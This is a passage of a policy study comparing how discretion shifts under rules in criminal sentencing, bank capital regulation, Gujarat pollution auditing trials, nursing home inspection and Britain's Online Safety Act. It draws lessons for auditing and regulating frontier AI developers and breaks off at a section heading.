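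The eight-county averages obscure a large shift in Ramsey County, which contains St. Paul. In 1978, felons there were 14 percentage points more likely to get a sentence bargain than similar felons in the six counties outside the Twin Cities. By 1982, they were 54 points less likely. Over the same years, they went from being 14 points more likely to have charges dismissed to 37 points more likely. This is what one would expect if lawyers had moved from bargaining over sentences to bargaining over charges. Miethe's data can't establish that the guidelines caused the shift, because several counties adopted their own plea policies.

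His samples also contain only people convicted of felonies. If prosecutors dropped more cases, or let more defendants plead to something less than a felony, those cases would not appear in them.

### How often prosecutors bargain and how much a bargain is worth

Miethe counted bargains, and a count can miss a change in how much prison time each bargain saves. In a hypothetical court, 40 of every 100 defendants plead guilty to a reduced charge, both before and after guidelines take effect. Before the guidelines, a judge who thinks the reduced charge is too lenient can sentence near the top of a wide range, so the reduction saves each defendant only three months, or 120 months in all. Under strict guidelines the judge can't compensate, and the same reduction saves each defendant nine months, or 360 in all. The rate of bargaining is the same, but the prosecutor's charge reductions now take three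 times as much time off prison sentences.

*Measuring and Explaining Charge Bargaining* (Piehl and Bushway, 2007) estimates the value of a charge bargain as the difference between two predicted sentences for each defendant, one based on the original charge and the other on the charge at conviction. The predictions use estimates, from each court's own cases, of how sentences depended on the charge, the defendant's record and a few personal characteristics.

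The study compared places rather than periods. Judges in King County, Washington, which contains Seattle, could depart from sentencing guidelines only for substantial and compelling reasons, while the guidelines in two Maryland counties were voluntary. The data covered 497 felony cases from May 1998 that ended in guilty pleas within a year. Maryland's prosecutors bargained more often, since 31 per cent of their cases ended with nothing worse than a misdemeanour, against 15 per cent in King County. They also seemed to make larger concessions. Bargaining cut the expected sentence by 22.2 per cent in Maryland and by 10.8 per cent in King County, which is the reverse of what the hydraulic claim predicts.

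But the two places had different defendants. Many of those in King County faced little or no prison on the original charge, so a bargain could not shorten their sentences much. Piehl and Bushway therefore applied each place's sentencing pattern to the other's defendants.

| Estimated cut in sentence from charge bargaining | Under Maryland's practice | Under King County's practice |
|---|---|---|
| For Maryland's defendants | 22.2% | 53.9% |
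| For King County's defendants | 8.5% | 10.8% |

In both rows, a bargain is worth more under the strict guidelines when the same defendants are compared under each system. The 53.9 per cent figure is a rough estimate, because it applies a formula fitted to 257 mostly minor Seattle cases to a more serious set of defendants. For King County's defendants, the gap is only 2.3 points. The comparison covers only three counties in two states, so many things besides the guidelines could explain the difference. Piehl and Bushway acknowledge this, and they don't claim to have measured prosecutors' total discretion.

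The District of Columbia adopted voluntary sentencing guidelines in June 2004, and two studies compare charging in one court there before and after the change. For his dissertation, *Displaced Discretion*, Vance (2009) collected the charging records by hand for 881 felony convictions from the two periods and found no significant displacement of discretion. In an article also titled *Displaced Discretion*, Vance and Oleson (2014) counted reductions in charges, dropped charges and steps down the severity scale in the same court. Most of the changes were not statistically significant.

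In *Weighing the Value of the Bargain*, Bushway, Oleson and Richmond then applied the Piehl and Bushway method to 266 sentences from before the guidelines and 263 from after. Charge bargaining was as frequent as before, but its value rose slightly, from a 30.3 per cent cut in the expected sentence to 35.9 per cent. They read this as a modest shift of discretion to prosecutors, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance in samples this small (p = 0.25). The study provides stronger evidence that the choice of measure affects the result than that discretion moved.

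The District was also a weak test because judges could ignore the guidelines, and those who followed them still had a lot of room. The range for a robber with little or no record was 18 to 60 months. Lawyers in the District did say that bargaining had become easier because both sides could now predict the sentence each charge would bring, which suggests how guidelines could still help prosecutors.

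Plea bargaining changed much more in Indiana when the state moved to fixed sentences. It rose from 62.4 to 78.4 per cent of cases, according to research cited by Vance and Oleson. The rise alone doesn't show that fixed sentences caused it, since prosecutors also bargain more when crime goes up and they have too many cases to try.

### Choices made before the records begin

Most studies of sentencing start at conviction, after prosecutors have already made many of their decisions. Rehavi and Starr linked records from four federal agencies to follow people from arrest to sentence. Their main sample was 36,659 black and white male US citizens arrested in fiscal years 2006 to 2008 for offences other than drug and immigration offences. They compared men who were arrested for the same offence and had similar criminal histories.

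Black men received sentences almost 10 per cent longer than those of comparable white men, and their odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence were 1.75 times as high. The prosecutor's initial decision whether to bring such a charge could account for more than half of the otherwise unexplained sentencing gap. A comparison of people convicted of the same offence would have missed this effect because it would have taken the prosecutor's choice of charge as given.

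Rehavi and Starr show who has discretion, but not that the guidelines moved it there. All their cases come from after 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that judges no longer had to follow the federal guidelines, so they have no earlier period for comparison. The offence recorded at arrest is also only an approximate measure of what somebody did.

In *The Arc of the Pendulum*, Stith (2008) argues that the federal guidelines moved discretion to prosecutors, and increasingly to the Justice Department's headquarters in Washington. Congress's drafters had foreseen this danger. The commission that wrote the guidelines tried to prevent it by having judges sentence people for what they had actually done, whatever the charge, and the Justice Department ordered its prosecutors to limit their use of discretion. But federal sentences were so severe that prosecutors could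 extract guilty pleas by threatening to apply the guidelines in full. Stith bases her case on legal history, and she doubts that statistics could settle it, because nobody can check how accurately judges report whether they followed the guidelines.

This may explain why Minnesota looks different. Its commission kept punishments within the capacity of the state's prisons, so prosecutors there had less to threaten defendants with and less reason to spare them sentences that judges and lawyers alike thought absurd. But the guidelines didn't govern terms in local jails, which left judges some discretion. Piehl and Bushway cite later research which found that judges and prosecutors used jail more after the guidelines took effect, particularly when the prisons were crowded.

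The evidence from Minnesota and the District gives little support to the strict version of the hydraulic claim, that all the lost discretion reappears elsewhere. Partial relocation is harder to rule out, because the two most reassuring studies counted bargains without measuring what they were worth. Nearly all of this research also examines whether outcomes became less equal between defendants, which is only one of the things discretion can affect.

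### Banks that estimate their own risk

In banking, the discretion went to the firms the rules were meant to restrain, unlike in sentencing, where it went to prosecutors. Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, writes the international standards for how much capital banks need, and each country puts those standards into law.

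The basic capital requirement is 8 per cent of a bank's *risk-weighted* assets. Under the committee's first agreement, of 1988, almost every loan to a company had a risk weight of 100 per cent, so a loan of 1,000,000 needed 1,000,000 × 100% × 8% = 80,000 of capital. This uniform weight left no room for judgement about the borrower. A loan to a solid company needed as much capital as one to a company near bankruptcy, which gave banks a reason to prefer the riskier borrower, who paid more interest.

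Basel II, agreed in 2004, allowed banks to use their own risk models if their supervisor approved them. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year and, in the more advanced version, how much it would lose. It enters these estimates into a formula fixed by the Basel Committee. If the resulting risk weight is 40 per cent, a loan of 1,000,000 requires 1,000,000 × 40% × 8% = 32,000 in capital. The 8 per cent and the formula are both rules, but the bank now supplies the estimates used to calculate how much capital it must hold.

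Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested what banks did with this freedom in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using records of individual loans in Germany. German banks moved to the new system one type of loan at a time, under plans agreed with their supervisors. For several years, then, a bank had some loans whose capital depended on its model and others that still had fixed weights. The researchers could therefore compare loans within the same bank in the same year, so a recession or a badly run bank couldn't easily explain the result.

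Banks reported lower probabilities of default for the loans that had already moved than for those still waiting, yet the loans that had moved defaulted more often and lost more money. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and his colleagues estimated that banks underpredicted the default rate on these loans by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, or five to ten defaults per 1,000 loans. Banks with more to gain from low estimates understated the risk more.

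An honest mistake could explain part of this, particularly as the change came just before the financial crisis and banks had fitted their models to calmer years. But banks charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the new system while telling their supervisors that these loans were safer, which makes an honest mistake harder to believe. Their lending staff seem to have judged the risk more accurately than the models the banks used for regulation. Banks and supervisors didn't choose at random which loans would move to the new system first, which weakens the study's design. Loan records also can't show who inside a bank knew that an estimate was too low.

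In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. Had each bank used the typical estimate instead of its own, a capital ratio of 10 per cent would have changed by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction at a few banks, though by no more than 1 point at most of them. Some of this variation must be honest disagreement, but supervisors had approved models that produced noticeably different estimates for the same borrowers.

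### The output floor

In response, supervisors agreed in December 2017 to limit how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using the models. Under the *output floor*, a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 per cent of what they would be under the regulators' standard weights. If a bank had only the loan above, the floor would raise its required capital from 32,000 to 1,000,000 × 72.5% × 8% = 58,000.

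| How the bank calculates capital for a loan of 1,000,000 | Risk weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight | 100% | 80,000 |
| Bank's own model | 40% | 32,000 |
| Bank's own model, with the floor binding | 72.5% | 58,000 |

The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each loan. Suppose the bank has a second loan of 1,000,000 that its model weights at 110 per cent. Its modelled total is then 1,500,000. The floor is 72.5 per cent of 2,000,000, or 1,450,000, so it has no effect, and the first loan still adds only 32,000. The bank keeps its discretion over individual loans unless its modelled total falls below the floor.

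Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds. Australia has applied it in full since January 2023. The EU's regulation sets it at 50 per cent for 2025 and 55 per cent for 2026, and applies it in full from 2030. British regulators chose to introduce it in January 2027 and apply it in full in 2030. Canada had reached 67.5 per cent when its supervisor suspended further increases in February 2025. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and, after fierce opposition from the banks, promised to rewrite it.

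The EU also made an exception that gives banks back some discretion. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may use a standard weight of 65 per cent instead of 100 for a company with no credit rating if the bank itself estimates the company's probability of default at 0.5 per cent or less. For these companies, the floor therefore depends on the banks' own estimates, which it is meant to limit. If the loan above qualified, the floor would fall from 58,000 to 37,700.

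### From thousands of cases to a handful of developers

Nobody could run these studies on frontier AI. Bushway and his colleagues had 529 sentences and still couldn't distinguish a rise of nearly six points in the value of a bargain from chance. Twenty major releases in four years would give far fewer cases, and the models would change over that time, so a before-and-after comparison of release decisions would almost certainly miss any shift that wasn't enormous. This kind of research has the best prospects for the duty to report incidents, because reports may become numerous enough to analyze, provided that someone also records the events developers decided not to report.

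We can therefore learn little about AI from the rates in these studies, but more from the conditions behind them. A developer that runs its own tests would have a clearer motive than Minnesota's prosecutors had, because it would earn revenue from a release, and it is hard to say whether anything would restrain it as the courthouse restrained them. A few companies would deal with the same officials year after year, which might encourage the companies to behave well or make the officials reluctant to challenge them.

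Banking is closer to AI regulation than sentencing is, in that the regulated firm produces the evidence. But companies default often enough that a bank's low estimates show up in its records within a few years, and an AI regulator would lack that check. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its model at 1 in 10,000 when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years is about 99.9 per cent under the developer's estimate and 99.0 per cent under the true figure. A regulator that saw no accident in a decade would therefore have almost no evidence about which figure was right.

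A regulator in that position could copy the output floor by requiring minimum safeguards however well a model does in its developer's tests. It would need a standard measure of risk that it could calculate without the developer's help. Bank supervisors already had the old fixed risk weights, which were crude but usable. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power, which may be too poor a guide to danger for this purpose. If so, the regulator would have to rely on outsiders to check the developer's tests.

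## Field experiments with pollution auditors and inspectors

In 1996 the High Court in Gujarat, a state in western India, began requiring industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by outsiders. The legal limits on pollution are exact numbers, but the plants chose and paid the auditors who took the readings. In 2009 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan began two randomised trials with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. In the first they changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. In the second they added government inspections and took away officials' choice of where to send the extra inspectors. Neither trial changed the pollution limits, so any effect had to come through the people who measured pollution and enforced the limits.

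### The price of a false report

The auditors worked under strict rules. Each team needed four members with specified degrees, had to renew its certificate every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. The regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) cites both auditors and plants as saying that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (then about $210 to $320). A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business.

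In the researchers' model, a false report costs a plant more than an honest one by

qV − ΔV,

where q is the chance that the regulator discovers the lie, V is the future business an auditor loses if struck off, and ΔV is the extra business it gains from being known as lenient.

Suppose V is 100,000 rupees and ΔV is 5,000. If the regulator discovers one lie in 100, the difference is 1,000 − 5,000 = −4,000, so the false report is the cheaper one. A plant that could clean up for 12,000 has no reason to do so. If the chance of discovery rises to 20 per cent, the false report costs 15,000 more than an honest one, and the plant does better to clean up, as long as the fine for an honest bad report would also exceed 12,000. (These figures are invented.)

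### What the researchers changed

The first trial covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to audits by private firms. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new scheme for the audit years 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new scheme, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

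The lottery removed discretion over the choice of auditor, but it also gave the auditor new power over the plant, which could no longer hire someone else. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *New approach to emissions auditing*, set fees mattered partly because they stopped assigned auditors from extorting money from plants. With the repeat readings, auditors still took the measurements, but somebody else might check them.

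### Readings just under the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If auditors were reporting what they found, their readings should have been spread out much like the repeat readings.

| Share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
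|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new scheme | 39% | 14% |

The repeat readings did not bunch under the limit, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass. Auditors also reported some very clean plants as just under the limit. Duflo and colleagues think they did this because writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than taking and documenting a proper sample.

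Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings showed it. The new scheme cut this gap by 23 points. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditors worked for plants in both groups. These auditors reported higher pollution at plants under the new scheme, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

Laziness can't explain all the false reports either. Auditors falsified water readings more often than air readings, even though air samples take more time and money to collect. False readings were most common for the pollutants that the regulator cited most often when it acted against plants.

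Pollution also fell. The 2012 draft put the average reduction at 0.165 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. A later summary, University of Chicago Urban Labs' *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, gives 0.21. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network that ran the project, describes a 28 per cent cut in emissions. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, fell from about 300 milligrams per litre to 150. The limit for waste that received no further treatment was 30.

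Many plants therefore cut their pollution but still exceeded the legal limits. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance, and the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10 per cent of the time when pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but more than 70 per cent of the time when it was above ten times the limit. The officials were in practice enforcing a second, higher limit, as the British police do with their speeding thresholds.

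The trial can't show which part of the new scheme produced the results, because every treated plant got all of it. Auditors' readings rose in the second year, when accuracy pay began, once the researchers allowed for existing trends. But they did not randomise that change, and the share of readings reported as compliant unexpectedly rose as well. The scheme's value is also uncertain. Duflo and colleagues estimated the extra cost of auditing and checking at roughly $580 per plant a year and the benefit at $7,275 per plant, but they based the benefit on pollution charges in China and Colombia and couldn't rule out that the scheme had no net benefit.

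Gujarat's regulator nevertheless adopted much of it. Its January 2015 guidelines introduced random assignment of auditors and random checks, and ended bargaining over fees, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*.

Papers on AI audits contain similar ideas. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that an auditor's pay should not depend on the result. This would rule out an explicit reward for a favourable report, but an auditor chosen by the developer may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) addresses that incentive more directly by favouring auditors chosen by a regulator or accreditation body, or paid from a central fund. The Gujarat results fit this approach better, although they came from a package that also included repeat readings.

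### More inspections, assigned by lot

Inspectors, unlike the auditors, work for the regulator. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the second trial, in which researchers randomly selected half of 960 plants for extra inspections. The 960 included the 473 plants from the audit trial, and the researchers split the audit groups evenly between the two arms to measure each treatment separately.

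According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each treated plant was certain to get one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 0.66 chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three a year. The project hired recently retired staff of the regulator to help carry out the inspections. Officials could not choose which treated plants got the added visits, but they could still inspect any plant on their own initiative. The 2013 report gives preliminary results.

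| Per plant | Extra inspections | Usual inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 3.14 | 1.39 |
| Citations for violations during the trial | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Warnings of closure | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Orders to close | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Water or electricity cut off | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Inspections, citations and warnings all rose sharply, but the differences in closure orders and utility cut-offs were small enough to be due to chance. Pollution was about 0.1 standard deviations lower at the treated plants, which could also have been due to chance. The 2018 paper reports only a slight increase in compliance.

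The added inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials chose themselves, because officials already had some idea of where to look. Duflo and colleagues estimate that officials inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while a plant they expected to be among the dirtiest might get ten visits. A lottery sent many of the extra visits to plants that officials had been leaving alone, often with reason. A moderately dirty plant could expect a letter, which carries no penalty. Plants far over the limit might have to close, but officials may already have known about most of them.

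### Estimating what the officials' choice was worth

The trial added inspections and also took away officials' choice of where to make them, so the results alone can't show how much officials would have achieved by directing the extra inspections themselves. Duflo and colleagues used a model to separate the two effects.

The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) uses the regulator's files to trace one plant that officials inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close the following January. Sixteen days later, the plant installed equipment to cut its pollution. Officials returned twice and ordered it to close again in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the regulator lifted the order in June.

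The model represents such a history as a game in which the regulator and the plant take turns. The regulator may warn, punish, inspect again or accept the situation, and the plant may comply or do nothing. The amount plants spend to avoid punishment suggests how much they fear it. A plant that spends 100,000 rupees on a filter, for instance, presumably expects to lose more if it does nothing. The researchers combined such estimates with a model of how officials choose plants to inspect, then simulated the same number of inspections at randomly chosen plants. The inspections that officials chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the random ones.

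That figure depends on several assumptions. The researchers assume that officials used whatever signs of pollution they had to achieve the largest reduction. Some officials may have had other aims, such as collecting bribes from dirty plants, which could produce a similar pattern of visits. The researchers also assume that the regulator responds to a given inspection result in the same way whether or not the plant belongs to the group with extra inspections. The evidence for this assumption is better, since the officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from, and the supplement reports no significant difference in how they followed up. Where the files show no further action within 60 days, the researchers assume that the regulator had accepted the plant's position.

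A threefold advantage over a lottery also doesn't mean that the officials chose well, since a good formula might have beaten both. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Later evidence from the United States suggests that formulas for choosing which workplaces to inspect are worth considering. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, allocated some of its inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. They estimated that using machine learning to pick workplaces could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. A regulator could turn such predictions into a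 binding list of places to inspect. This would take the choice away from individual officials without wasting visits on safe workplaces, but whoever designed the formula would still have to choose what it should predict.

Taking away a choice helped in the audit trial but probably did harm in the inspection trial. Political scientists' delegation models can explain the difference through the trade-off between knowledge and aims. A plant choosing its auditor knew a lot about its own pollution but wanted a favourable report. The officials knew less, but they seem to have wanted to find the worst polluters, so replacing their choice with a lottery lost useful information.

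### Applying the results to AI

Pollution is measured in agreed units, and an inspector can repeat a measurement cheaply. Sampling one air pollutant takes about half an hour, and repeating a fifth of the audits cost around $180 per plant a year. If the first auditor reports 140 milligrams of dust and the second finds 300, someone has to explain the difference.

Dangerous AI capabilities can't be measured in a standard unit, as pollution can. If a second team gets a model to give more help with a weapon than the first team did, the first may have been hiding something, or the second may have tried harder or had better tools. A regulator that can't tell which happened can't fairly disqualify the first team or base its pay on accuracy. Repeating the test would also cost far more than taking another sample from a chimney.

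Some AI safety duties are closer to the Gujarat case. A second auditor could check a developer's records to see whether it reported an incident within 72 hours or ran the tests that its safety framework promised. A judgement that the safeguards were adequate would be much harder to verify this way, because two competent auditors could disagree about the same evidence.

A regulator could still assign and pay auditors without a unit for measuring danger, but whether that would be enough is unknown. In the Gujarat model, an auditor on a flat fee will report honestly only if the risk of losing future business outweighs the gain from a reputation for leniency. Permanent random assignment would shrink that gain, since leniency would no longer bring in audits. With only a few frontier developers, though, an assigned auditor might still hope to sell them consulting work. *Outsider Oversight* suggests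 that an oversight board could decide whether to ban such sales.

The inspection results are harder to apply to AI because a regulator could visit every frontier developer. Its officials would choose which models, internal uses or safety claims to examine, rather than which companies to visit. A new agency may not know enough to choose these well, and a fixed checklist could have its inspectors examining the wrong things year after year. The agency could let officials choose most of what they examine and pick a few items at random, which would give it some evidence about what the officials were missing.

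## Case records from nursing homes, online safety and aircraft certification

The Gujarat trials could measure a reform's average effect, but they show less about how a particular inspector or engineer comes to make a choice that the written rules seemed to have settled. Case records can trace the steps that led to such a choice, so they can establish that a mechanism exists and how it works, but not how often it operates, partly because people tend to write up the cases that turned out strikingly well or badly.

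Three records relevant to safety duties cover how inspectors in two countries applied nursing home standards, how a British regulator turned a duty of care into codes, and how an American aircraft manufacturer came to certify much of its own work.

### Thirty-one standards against more than five hundred

In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 standards for nursing homes after negotiating them with the states, the industry, unions, professional bodies and consumer groups. Most were open-ended. One required a homelike environment, and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. American inspectors at that time worked from more than 500 federal standards, most of them far more specific. States had added their own, so inspectors in most states checked each home against over a thousand requirements.

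In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared how consistently inspectors applied the two sets of standards. They had expected the Australian standards to do badly, and in the early years of the research they apologised for them to American officials.

To measure agreement in Australia, the researchers sent an experienced nurse into each of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria during the official inspection. The nurse and the inspection team of two or three separately rated each of the 31 standards as met, needing action or needing urgent action. They then argued about their differences and heard the home's response. The nurse's and the team's total scores for each home had a reliability coefficient of 0.93 before this discussion and 0.96 afterwards, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, the nurse and the team independently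 gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare these results with American studies that counted how many of the violations one team found were also found by another.

| American study | When the second team inspected | Overlap in violations cited |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | About 30 days later | 8% |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | After a one-day interval | 25% of those the first team cited |
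| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | At the same time | 58% |

These percentages exaggerate the contrast because they leave out every standard that both teams marked as met. In the Wisconsin study, the teams cited 437 violations between them and disagreed on about 400. If each home faced 500 standards, the 20 homes would have produced 10,000 pairs of ratings, and the teams would have agreed on 96 per cent of them. But nearly all of that agreement would be worthless, since American inspectors often ticked "met" without checking. Australian inspectors couldn't reach high agreement that way, because fewer than half of the homes received a "met" on 12 of the 31 standards.

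Timing matters too. The Australian nurse saw the home on the same day as the official team, and the American study with the same arrangement had by far the best result of the three. The difference between the countries is therefore probably real but smaller than a comparison of 0.93 with 8 per cent suggests. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that all the samples were small and all the designs flawed.

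### How a long list of rules widens an inspector's choice

Their explanation comes from watching 44 inspections in the United States and 59 in Australia. American inspectors could not keep a thousand requirements in mind. They looked for bad care, as their professional training had taught them to recognise it, and agreed among themselves on what was seriously wrong. They then searched the regulations for a number to cite it under, and the team leader marked everything else as met. Depending on how hard they searched, they might find one, two or three violations for the same problem. One inspector added that they might find none and have to "mush it in".

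The regulation an inspector chose to cite affected the penalty. An inspector in Chicago explained that he or she could cite a problem under a regulation the home had already broken, which made it a repeat violation, or under a minor one with no real consequences. American prosecutors have much the same power when several charges fit the same conduct. But legislators had created the inspectors' discretion by writing so many overlapping rules, rather than by taking it away from a judge.

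Other choices were less deliberate. An inspector in the Midwest estimated that his colleagues never used most of their state's regulations and used a tenth of them repeatedly. A home administrator said that inspectors who were nurses found nursing problems and those who were pharmacists found pharmacy problems. One Chicago team thought a home's food was so bad that they could not investigate it properly before their deadline, so they marked every dietary standard as met and left the matter to a specialist. The dietician who came two weeks later marked many of the same standards as not met.

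Braithwaite and Braithwaite call this a paradox of discretion, writing that "the larger the smorgasbord of standards, the greater the discretion of regulators". That is too strong as a general law. The precision of a single numerical rule, such as a 72-hour deadline, doesn't give an inspector more discretion. Adding standards increases discretion only when the list is too long to apply in full, several entries fit the same facts, and nobody checks the entries that inspectors passed over.

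The same conditions could arise in an AI inspection. Suppose an agency writes 400 requirements for a developer's safety tests and gives four inspectors two weeks to check them. The inspectors will have to choose which requirements to check, and a developer that has failed on security might be cited only for its paperwork.

Australian inspectors formally had more discretion but had to account for how they used it. After each visit, the team met and filled in worksheets with the evidence for and against the home on every standard, then gave its reasons to the managers. If the home appealed against enforcement action, a review panel saw the worksheets. In Kenneth Culp Davis's terms, these procedures structured and checked the inspectors' discretion without confining it much.

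Tighter procedures had odd results in US nursing homes. Until October 1990, inspectors had to examine a random sample of residents, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite saw them cheat constantly. Some slipped in a resident who looked neglected, while others picked one with several medical problems to fill several categories at once. In New York, an inspector found a worsening pressure sore by watching the resident's treatment, and an evaluation recorded this as a mistake because the procedure called only for checking the medical chart.

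### Agreement on the surface, and a standard that drifted

Two inspectors can agree on a rating and both be wrong. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more, which Australian inspectors consistently missed. Australian teams would ask a home how it looked after residents' money, read its documents and reach the same rating as each other, but a full audit of the accounts might have uncovered fraud. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that the Australian process mainly found problems that "shallow digging" could expose.

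This limits what their results can show about AI regulation. Officials may agree that a developer's safeguards are adequate because they all read the same safety case and none of them tested the safeguards. Their consistency would then reflect their shared source of information.

The Australian standards also changed in practice, though their wording stayed the same. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports that the officials who started the programme meant to interpret the standards more strictly as homes improved. Inspectors were supposed to visit every year but struggled to visit even every two years. Consumer groups turned to other causes, and two industry associations competed to put up the most resistance to inspectors. By 1994 the department was treating the 31 standards as minimums and proudly citing the rising share of homes that met them.

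The decision about how much care was enough thus passed from reforming officials to more cautious ones, who were under pressure from the industry. Changing a numerical standard would have been visible, but officials could interpret "dignity" more leniently without announcing it, and few outsiders were still watching.

Australia later replaced the programme with accreditation, under which inspectors put more weight on a home's management systems and its records of improvement. By 2005, 92 per cent of homes held accreditation for the full three years. Further scandals followed, and in 2021 a Royal Commission blamed substandard care on both poor providers and "fundamental systemic flaws", as quoted in COTA Australia's *Final Report of Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety*. The commission also wanted an urgent review of the quality standards. The consultancy KPMG then examined whether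 the wording was clear and whether anyone could measure compliance, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Independent evaluation of Aged Care Quality Standards*. Because those were later standards, the commission's findings don't establish whether the original 31 worked, but they do show that broad wording had not given Australia a lasting solution.

The early results of the 1987 reform depended on motivated officials and attentive consumer groups as well as on its wording, and only the wording lasted. Admirers of the reform have tended to remember its first years. The Star Tribune's review of Philip Howard's book *The Rule of Nobody* described Australian homes that improved once staff could think for themselves instead of following checklists. A survey of 405 directors of nursing by Braithwaite and colleagues gives this account some support, since 70 per cent said their first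 inspection had encouraged them to improve care. The King's Fund (2025), reviewing evidence on the regulation of health and social care, likewise warns that relying too much on rules can make inspectors' judgements inconsistent.

### A duty of care written out as codes

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* is the closest existing parallel to the proposals for AI. It grew out of a campaign for a general duty of care on social media companies, and Parliament divided that duty into several narrower ones. A platform must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content, then take proportionate measures against the risks it identifies. The communications regulator, Ofcom, must issue codes of practice recommending measures for complying with these duties.

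The codes get much of their force from section 49, under which a platform that takes the measures recommended for a duty counts as having complied with that duty. A platform may take other measures instead, but it must keep a record of them, and Ofcom will judge whether they satisfy the Act.

A platform that carries out the measures recommended in a code therefore meets the duty the code covers, and Ofcom can't penalise it under that duty for not taking a further measure that would have been reasonable. In negligence law, by contrast, obeying a statute usually doesn't rule out liability.

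| Decision point | Who chooses under the Act |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Parliament, by type of service and connection to the UK |
| Which risks count | Parliament lists the priority offences; the platform works out how they could occur on its service |
| Threshold | The platform rates each risk; Ofcom sets the ratings and sizes at which a measure applies |
| Test method | The platform, with Ofcom's guidance on what evidence to use |
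| Whether mitigation is adequate | Ofcom, when it writes the code; afterwards nobody, if the platform follows it |
| Exceptions | The platform proposes other measures; Ofcom judges them |
| Enforcement | Ofcom, subject to appeal |

At the fifth point, the Act relocates a choice to Ofcom, which makes it once, in public, after consulting. This removes the choice from later cases, as Kaplow's analysis would predict for a rule.

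The platform keeps a good deal of influence through its own risk assessment. Ofcom's first codes include hash matching, in which software compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. The code recommends it for platforms with more than 7 million monthly UK users if their risk is medium or high, and for ordinary platforms with between 700,000 and 7 million only if their risk is high. A video platform with 2 million users should therefore install the software if it rates itself as high risk, but need not if it rates itself as medium.

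A platform that assesses its own risks is like a bank that supplies the default estimates for its own capital requirement. Two safeguards allow Ofcom to reject a rating that the evidence doesn't support. The law requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, and section 49 protects a platform's safety measures but not the assessment behind them. To reject a rating, though, Ofcom has to know enough about the service to dispute the platform's account.

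Ofcom had to make major judgments about which measures worked well enough to recommend, what they would cost, and how big a platform should be before it had to bear that cost. Ofcom, not Parliament, chose the figure of 7 million users. The Act restricts Ofcom's choices by requiring measures that are proportionate, technically feasible and clear enough for platforms to understand. The government can direct Ofcom to change a code on certain grounds, and Parliament can reject a code.

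### The floor that could become a ceiling

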